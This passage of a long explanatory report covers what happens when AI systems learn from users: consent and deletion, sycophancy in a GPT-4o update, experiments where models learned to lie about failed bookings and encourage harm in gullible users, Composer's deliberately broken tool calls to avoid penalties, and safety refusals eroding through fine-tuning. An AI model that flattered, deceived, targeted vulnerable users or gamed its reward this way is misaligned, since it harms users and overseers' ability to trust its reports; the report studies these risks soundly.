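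AI firms usually train on consumers' data unless the consumer opts out, but on business data only if the business opts in. Developers using Google's API can either pay for access or provide data in exchange. Customers with more bargaining power get stronger terms. For example, Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, its models and the related data under its contract to rent SpaceX's computers for $1.25 billion a month.

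King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford reached a similar conclusion about consumers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). They examined the privacy policies and related documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. The policies were often too vague to show what a company did with the data. Because the researchers could examine only documents, they couldn't test whether opting out worked.

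### What consent can cover

Someone who agrees to let a company train on their data can't easily know what they are agreeing to. A user might be happy for the company to learn that people dislike long answers, but not for it to store a description of the user's illness for five years. One setting usually covers both. Neither the user nor the company knows what a future model will be able to infer from the data.

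Conversations often concern people who had no chance to refuse data collection. If a manager pastes in an employee's appraisal and asks for a kinder version, only the manager could have refused. Coding sessions raise the same problem, because the code may belong to the programmer's client.

Withdrawing consent generally does not undo past training. A user who turns off Anthropic's training setting keeps new conversations out of later training runs, but models already trained on old ones do not change.

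### What deletion can mean

In principle, a company can easily delete a stored conversation by removing it from its servers and, after a delay, from its backups. But in May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order remained in force until late September.

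Removing a conversation's effect on a model is far harder than deleting the stored conversation. The only exact method is to retrain without the conversation, starting from a point before the model was trained on it. For a company that releases a new version every few months, a practical compromise is to leave the conversation out of the next training set and eventually retire the old model. The conversation's influence then ends when the old model is retired, provided the next model doesn't start from the old one's weights or train on its answers.

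A live loop has no natural end. Suppose a company updates its model every five hours, as Cursor did, and a user asks for deletion after 30 days. By then, 144 later checkpoints descend from the one that first learned from that user. The company could restore the checkpoint before it and repeat every update without the user's records. But the other customers reacted to the original models' outputs, so their reactions would no longer be on-policy data for the repeated run. Strictly, the company would have to discard a month of learning to honour one request.

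A personal adapter avoids the problem, because the company can simply delete it when the customer asks.

### Do models repeat what users tell them?

Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this for ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes stopped after a while and produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of requests.

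Those passages came mostly from the public web, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT would reveal one user's chats to another. Private conversations may be less exposed, because most appear only once in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, found that models were much more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times. But it also found that larger models memorised more, and some private details do recur, such as a password that a programmer pastes into every session.

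How much a model memorises also depends on how it learns. Pappu, Porter and colleagues compared several methods in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). A model was much less likely to memorise examples when it learned from them through a reward model and reinforcement learning than when it was trained to imitate them. This makes sense because a score carries little information about the text being scored. But reinforcement learning usually did not remove what a model had already memorised, and training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers led to more memorisation than reinforcement learning did. A loop like Tab's may therefore carry a lower risk of memorisation than one that trains a model to copy good conversations, although nobody has published such a comparison for a live product.

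### What regulators have decided

European regulators have not banned training on users' data, but they hold that data protection law can still apply to a model trained on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from the model or use the model to identify people. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

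The Board also decided that companies don't always need consent. They can rely on a "legitimate interest" if the training is necessary for it and people's rights don't outweigh it. The test includes whether people could reasonably expect such a use, and a clear way to object helps the company's case. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to correct the problem and, as a last resort, to delete the model.

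European cases about training AI on users' posts have had mixed results. In August 2024, after Ireland's regulator went to court, the social network X agreed to stop using certain public posts by Europeans to train Grok. The regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. A month later, a German court refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users. These cases concerned public posts, and training on private conversations ought to be harder to justify.

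The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly acts when a company breaks its own promises or treats consumers unfairly. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts, to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to permit AI training could be unfair or deceptive. A company that announces the change clearly and provides a working opt-out is in a much stronger legal position, which helps explain why recent policy changes have taken that form.

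### The case for using the data

Companies have a reasonable case for learning from their users. Anthropic told consumers that their data would make its models more useful and strengthen its defences against scams and other abuse. GitHub trained on data from Microsoft employees and reported that programmers then accepted more suggestions in several languages. Users' corrections can also supply information that a model lacks, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, and everyone who uses a model benefits when it stops repeating a mistake.

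These are good arguments for collecting some data, but they don't by themselves show that the training setting should be on by default. Suppose only 5% of people ever change the setting. The company then gets data from 95% of users if it is on by default and from 5% if it is off. In the earlier example, the larger company's error rate on common requests would be 10.05% with the setting on by default and 10.22% with it off, a difference that hardly justifies taking data from people who haven't thought about it. On rare requests, however, the error rate would be 15.1% with it on and 32.4% with it off.

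The companies' argument is therefore strongest for unusual requests, such as a question about a rare disease or obscure software, but these are also the conversations most likely to identify the person who wrote them. When a company wants a particular unusual conversation, it could ask the user for permission or offer payment. This would cost more than a default setting, and the people who accepted might not be typical, but users would at least know which conversation the company wanted.

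## What happens when a system is optimised for users' reactions?

Training on users' reactions rewards a system for whatever produces a good reaction. The system can get one by doing the task well, or it can change the reaction itself by hiding a failure, flattering the user or gradually altering what the user wants. A training method that depends only on the reward reinforces all of these behaviours in the same way.

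Suppose a travel assistant tries to book a flight and gets an error. If it reports the error, 20% of users press thumbs-up and the rest press thumbs-down. If it says the flight is booked, 90% press thumbs-up, since they can't see the error. With a reward of 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, the honest reply gets an average reward of −0.6 and the false one gets 0.8, so training makes the false reply more likely. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It can happen even if the company reads every reaction correctly and nobody tries to poison the data.

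### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

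OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

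Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which answer has the higher total depends on how much weight each signal has.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
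| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 20% and two separate changes each add 10 points, the candid answer still wins when either change is tested alone, but the flattering answer wins when both are made.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release. The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model, which it later described as the wrong call.

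The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so a model that has learned to win approval should do well on them whether or not its answers are any better. The testers' doubts were more informative because they came from people who weren't looking for reassurance or advice.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

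This was a batch update, one of five major updates to the model in about a year, so a system can learn the wrong thing from its users even when it learns slowly. The slow schedule gave testers time to object and left OpenAI a well-understood version to go back to. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and doesn't say how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal, so the case is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy but provides little evidence of how much they contribute by themselves.

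The company promised to block releases over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgement, let users opt into a trial phase, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, it also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has consequences the user notices later. But long-term satisfaction is still a reaction, and a person may stay satisfied for years with an assistant that always takes their side.

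### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

A controlled experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how far this process can go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model whose developer had trained it to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who approved or disapproved of its replies. The researchers trained the model on those verdicts and used the new version in the next round.

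The researchers chose four settings in which a user might approve of something harmful.

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
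| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks so that the user takes the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Much of this followed from the design, since every simulated user rewarded the behaviour. But the design didn't guarantee that such simple training would overcome the model's safety training so quickly.

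The more important experiment used the first setting but made only 2% of the users exploitable. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and gave sensible feedback. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% and kept giving everyone else ordinary advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other clues to recognise the users who would reward it.

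Some arithmetic shows why training favours this and why a company might miss it. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval by 50 percentage points among the 2% and lowers it by 50 points among the rest. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 48 points overall. A model that encouraged only the 2% would gain one point, which would look like a small success in an A/B test. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the 2%.

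Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the first setting. But they improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which had often failed to detect the problem, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

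The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better but was unreliable. When the filter removed conversations in which the model lied about a booking, the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the personal and political settings, the filter caught most harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

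The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, so it wasn't limited to one small model. No real people took part, though, and the researchers call the risky-choice setting unrealistic. The experiment is strong evidence that training can lead a model to identify and exploit a small group of users who reward harm, but it doesn't show how many such users a real product has, or how much their reactions would count among millions of others.

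Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai, whose engagement experiments are described above. They suggest that this training could have caused the behaviour, but a few cases can't establish that, especially as other companies may train on feedback without disclosing it.

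### What other research confirms and disputes

Other studies support the idea that people reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an analysis of the human preference data that Anthropic released for training. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. A separate study of 11 models found that they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research on personal advice, which found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

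Flattery can affect users themselves as well as the ratings they give. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who talked to sycophantic models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also trusted these models more and judged them less biased, so asking users whether an assistant is biased could understate the problem.

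The main dispute is about where sycophancy comes from. Perez and colleagues found it in models trained only to predict text, before any training on people's preferences, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that a later test on OpenAI's models of this kind didn't reproduce the result. If some sycophancy comes from the training text, a company can't remove it just by ignoring users' ratings. Measuring sycophancy takes more than counting agreements, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore labels each user's claim by how valid it is and how much is at stake, to separate proper agreement from cases where the model should have corrected the user.

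Systems that learn from follow-up messages instead of ratings could also learn users' mistakes. Models accept an objection more easily when it comes as the next message in a conversation, and casual remarks sway them more than formal criticism, even when the user gives no reasons. In self-distillation, the teacher sees the user's follow-up. If it accepts a confident but mistaken objection, training could turn one user's error into the model's default answer.

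The closest evidence from real people is a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, in which training on human evaluations led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were not ordinary users, and a model generally has no information about the individual evaluator. So only the simulations have shown models targeting particular kinds of people.

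### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor's live training of Composer produced two cases of reward hacking with real users, neither involving flattery. In both, the model found a response that the reward failed to penalise.

Composer works by calling tools, and a badly formed call fails. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any training example that contained one. Composer learned to make badly formed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

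Training can encourage a behaviour it never rewarded. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a certain task. An honest attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes attempts less likely. Other responses must then become more likely, and a broken call is the only response that never causes a negative update. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an attempt is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success.

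The second case was the fall in editing described earlier, when Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If an edit earns 1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user rejects it, and a question earns 0, then asking scores better on average whenever the chance of rejection is above 50%, even if the request was clear.

Tab's reward also makes suggesting nothing the safe choice, but it does so by design. This works because the programmer hasn't asked for anything and can keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for a change, and an unnecessary question delays it.

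Cursor still wanted Composer to ask some questions, because some requests are ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula for the revised reward, but one possibility is a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.4 in the example above, Composer would earn the most reward by asking only when an edit had less than a 30% chance of acceptance.

### Do real users expose cheating?

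Jackson and colleagues accept that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking than simulation does, since every step from collecting data to calculating the reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that hacks are less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That is true by definition, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want.

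Cursor's example only partly supports the argument. Users could see every needless question, and some were presumably annoyed, but their reactions didn't correct the behaviour. The company found it through its own monitoring. Users' objections can correct a fault automatically only if users notice it and respond in a way that lowers the reward.

When users can't see the result, the argument fails at the first step. The simulated travellers couldn't see that their bookings had failed, and Kongsilp's customers thanked an agent that hadn't cancelled their flights. The same can happen with code. Suppose a program that imports customer records keeps crashing, and a coding agent stops the crashes by skipping every damaged record. The user sees the program run, keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so both signs of quality that Cursor has described look good. If someone notices the missing records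 two months later, a company that updates its model every five hours could already have released nearly 300 more checkpoints.

Simulation has an advantage here because its designer can check the database, run tests that the model has never seen and penalise a false report of success. Such hidden tests show whether the work was done better than live users' reactions do, though users are better judges of whether an answer suited them. A system that learns from live use could use both, but only for tasks where somebody can write such a test.

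### How a learner changes its own data

A system can also get better reactions by changing the people who react. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender that aims to predict clicks. It can become more accurate by learning what its readers like, but also if its readers become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave. Such a change in the readers is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's data that the system itself has caused.

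Such a shift can be desirable. A collision warning, for example, is meant to change the data about collisions by making drivers brake. But a system may also gain from a shift nobody wanted. An algorithm that considers only the next click shouldn't learn to cause one, because changing readers today brings more clicks only later. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to change readers is then hidden from the algorithm, and they tested whether it stays hidden.

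In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round but gained it a full point in the next. A learner that considered only the current round should never cooperate, and simple algorithms of this kind behaved as expected. But when the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best, many cooperated. The selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier choices, even though no individual learner had begun to plan ahead. A standard method called Q-learning also failed the test by cooperating in three of five runs, without any such selection.

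The researchers then built a toy news site, in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article were more likely to return. Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more, and the audience usually ended up with only one type of reader. The site's rules guaranteed some change in interests, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

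Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own past influence, nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests. It didn't work on the toy news site.

A company that runs several versions of a recommender for weeks and keeps the one with the highest engagement may also favour a version that has changed its users, even if each version was designed to optimise only for the next click. Automated searches for better ranking models, like the one in *AutoLR*, could select such versions faster.

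### When retraining follows its own influence

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of predictions that affect what they predict. In one example, a bank considers a borrower risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, and the theory describes what retraining leads to when the model is causing the change.

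Suppose a video service has one setting, θ, for how sensational its recommendations are, and tries to match its users' average taste. Their taste depends partly on what they have been watching, and its average is 1 + 0.5θ. The service starts with θ = 1. After each release, the engineers measure the average taste and set θ to that value.

| Release | θ | Average taste that results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
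| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 |
| In the long run | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The setting moves from 1 towards 2, where 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. By then, the service has doubled the sensationalism of its recommendations, and those recommendations account for half of users' final taste. To the engineers, this looks like a success because each release fits its users better than the one before.

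More frequent updates would reach this point sooner only if people's tastes changed as quickly. Ten updates bring θ to within 0.001 of 2. That would take ten months with monthly releases and about two days with a release every five hours. Few people's tastes are likely to change that much in two days, so the pace at which users' tastes change would probably limit the speed of a live loop.

Retraining settles down in this example because a change of 1 in θ moves taste by only 0.5. If it moved taste by 1, each release would raise θ by another 1 without end. The general condition is:

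ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data moves when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β limits how fast the gradient can change. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which means it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, so the proof doesn't apply to a language model's weights. In other cases there may be no stable point. For example, if a traffic app sends everyone to the road it predicts will be clear, that road fills up, and the app then sends everyone back to the other road.

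A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows this. Suppose a site has two equal groups of readers. Left alone, one group would click on 70% of political stories and the other on 30%. For every 10 points the site's prediction for a group is above or below 50%, that group's true click rate moves 2.5 points in the same direction.

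| | Predicted click rates | Actual click rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Model with the smallest error | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

The second model's predictions are exaggerated, but its total error is lower because it has pushed the two groups apart and made each reader's clicks easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later review of the field, calls this steering rather than learning. It compares a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data a model produces there never contradicts the model.

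Ordinary retraining would stop at the stable model. But a company that tried several versions and kept the one with the smallest error after release could end up with the exaggerated one. Krueger and colleagues found the same danger with selection.

### Do recommenders change what people want?

The theory assumes that the system influences users. Experiments have found mixed results on whether real recommenders change people's preferences, and by how much.

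*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

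Luo and colleagues think that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they already liked it. The campaign showed them more, they watched it, and the recommender learned to keep supplying similar videos. That is plausible, but it is hard to rule out from viewing records alone that people came to like the videos by watching them. Either way, a campaign meant to protect users produced training data that increased their use.

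Surveys can test for changes in attitudes more directly. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of switching feeds rather than keeping the same one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
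|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, because about three times as many people started with the algorithm on as with it off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those activists after it was switched off.

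Switching the algorithm on shifted people's political attitudes modestly, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. It had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. Hodler and the other researchers suggest, in a summary from the University of St.Gallen, that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to shift. The experiment tested X's whole feed, so the results don't separate the effect of learning from users' reactions from the effect of the company's other choices.

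In earlier experiments during the 2020 US election, however, replacing the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine also found little evidence that they trap people in filter bubbles. The X experiment suggests one possible explanation for the Facebook result. If an algorithm changes people's attitudes when they first use it, switching it off years later may have no detectable effect. But the platforms also differ in their content and owners, so this explanation remains unproven.

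Outside politics, *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week experiment with Spotify users on tools for exploring new music. The experiment left some lasting change in the users' profiles, though a listener might have wanted such a change.

On X, turning the algorithm off didn't return people to where they had started. The basic version of performative prediction leaves out such lasting effects, because it assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. If users of the video service behaved like those on X, engineers could undo an update by restoring θ = 1 and have exactly the same model back, but the users' original taste wouldn't return.

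*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a proposal by Carroll and colleagues for recommenders that estimate how a suggestion will change people's preferences before making it, and avoid undesirable changes. Somebody then has to decide which changes are undesirable. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer to remove a system's incentive to influence preferences, without rewarding it for keeping them fixed. A recommender rewarded for keeping preferences fixed might hide an article whose good arguments would have changed someone's mind.

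## Can a model's values and safeguards change as it learns in use?

A system that learns from people may change both their behaviour and its own. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest, and they test for both before release. Learning after release could gradually weaken these safeguards, even if every user means well.

The safeguards of a model that learns in use may weaken even without an attacker if two premises hold. The first, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, is that nothing separates the weights behind refusals from the weights behind other abilities, so an update meant to improve the code a model writes can also disturb its refusals. The second is that data from live use records people trying to get their work done, and nobody has chosen it to keep the model safe.

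The Initiative gives the example of users who push back when a coding assistant refuses to help them, saying that they test security for a living. Most are telling the truth, but suppose three out of 100 want to break into somebody's computer. If the assistant gives way, all 100 users are satisfied, and the three victims leave no feedback. Training on user satisfaction would therefore teach the assistant to give way every time. This is plausible, but the Initiative offers no measurements to support it.

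### Can harmless training weaken refusals?

The best-known evidence for the first premise dates from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, both of which normally refused harmful requests. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Training on Alpaca, a standard collection of harmless instructions and answers, made both models less safe, and 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies got the worst grade. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was instead trained on ten examples that taught it to put obedience first, 87.3% of its replies did. Those ten examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them.

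Later work has narrowed the finding. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary training on maths problems still made two open models substantially less safe, but that a method designed to preserve refusals kept them much safer. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless requests they had tended to refuse. This also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, but only if the new answers differed enough from how the model initially tended to respond and the model couldn't learn them through a superficial shortcut. Users who complain about needless refusals could supply such examples.

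The training method also matters. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on maths or coding by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, with models trained to imitate written solutions. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful replies fell by about 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 after imitation. The two groups learned from different data, which may explain part of the gap.

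Cho and colleagues also derive a condition under which reinforcement learning should leave safety alone. If training maximises reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result is:

p(r) = p₀(r) × e^(g(r)/β) / Z

Here p₀(r) and p(r) are the probabilities of a response of type r before and after training. The reward for that type is g(r), β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

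Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses. If training rewards only correct answers to maths problems, both responses earn 0 and their probabilities stay the same. But if the reward is the user's approval, complying may earn 1 and refusing 0. With β at 0.5, compliance would rise to 45%. The encouraging result for maths therefore doesn't apply to a product that learns from approval.

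These studies support a weaker version of the argument. Other training can damage safeguards, but the damage depends on the data, the reward and the method. The second premise holds only by default, since a company can filter its data or add examples of good refusals. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about learning in live use, because the researchers trained each model on a fixed collection of examples or problems, with no live users.

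### Narrow lessons with wide effects

Training a model on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. The models' behaviour then conflicted with their developers' intentions in unrelated areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues chose the insecure examples deliberately, but users can also teach a model similar behaviour. Hillel and colleagues showed that votes could teach a small model to write insecure code.

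Anthropic found a similar effect in 2025 when it studied reward hacking in training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a summary of that study, describes tests of successive checkpoints. Once the rate of successful hacks in a training step passed 2%, misalignment scores rose on every test, including tests of deception and of harmful actions by agents. After standard safety training, the model appeared safe in chat but still behaved badly as an agent.

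Telling the model in one line of the training prompt that hacking was acceptable limited the wider misalignment. Anthropic hypothesises that the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission broke the association. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary that quotes this explanation, objects that changing the prompt's wording is not a fix. Anthropic's experiment didn't involve learning in use. Composer did learn reward hacks from live use, but Cursor's account describes only the hacks, so it is unclear whether they affected the model's behaviour more widely.

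OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. In training, the reward for this personality happened to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses.

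The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, although only answers written with them earned the reward. Later training can reinforce such a habit if it reuses the model's own answers as examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor did.

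The reward in this case came from OpenAI, not users, and the models changed between releases, so it is another analogy for learning in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues also treat the goblins and emergent misalignment as effects of one-off training, and argue that gradual learning gives such effects more opportunities to appear. That seems right, at least when a deployed model keeps training on its own earlier answers.

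### Agents that learn from their own experience

Studies of self-improving agents are closer to learning in use, because the agents learn from their own activity. Shao and colleagues tested several designs. In one, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Its replies to harmful requests gradually became less safe during training, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

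Agents with fixed weights became less safe too. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After it completed three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and the strategies it drew from them were added to its prompt, it refused only 54.4%. In a customer service simulation, an agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and suddenly began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

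*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect more carefully. Seven models completed harmless tasks and stored what they learned as notes to retrieve later. All seven then became more likely to carry out harmful tasks. To check whether longer prompts caused this, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful tasks in a web browser.

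| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes was evidently the main cause. Notes about finished tasks contain guidance on how to act and little on when to stop, and retrieving more of them made GPT-4o even less safe. But some of the change came from greater competence. In household tasks, between 18% and 39% of each model's newly unsafe responses arose mainly because the notes helped it format its output correctly.

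When Zhao and colleagues added notes about refusing harmful tasks, GPT-4o became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks. A company would therefore have to balance experience of refusing harmful tasks with experience of completing harmless ones, which is difficult if it can't predict what users will ask.

These experiments weaken the first premise and strengthen the conclusion. Keeping the weights fixed isn't complete protection, because safeguards can erode anyway. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work, including the study by Shao and colleagues, for not showing that self-improvement caused the failures, which could have been due to chance or other factors. The equal-length test by Zhao and colleagues addresses part of that criticism. But all these agents learned from benchmarks and simulations, so the results don't show how fast a commercial product would change.

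### Three ways a model's goals could change

A model that loses a safeguard, such as refusing harmful requests, is easier to misuse. A change in its goals is a different risk, because the model might then do harm that nobody asked for. Learning in use could cause such a change in at least three ways.

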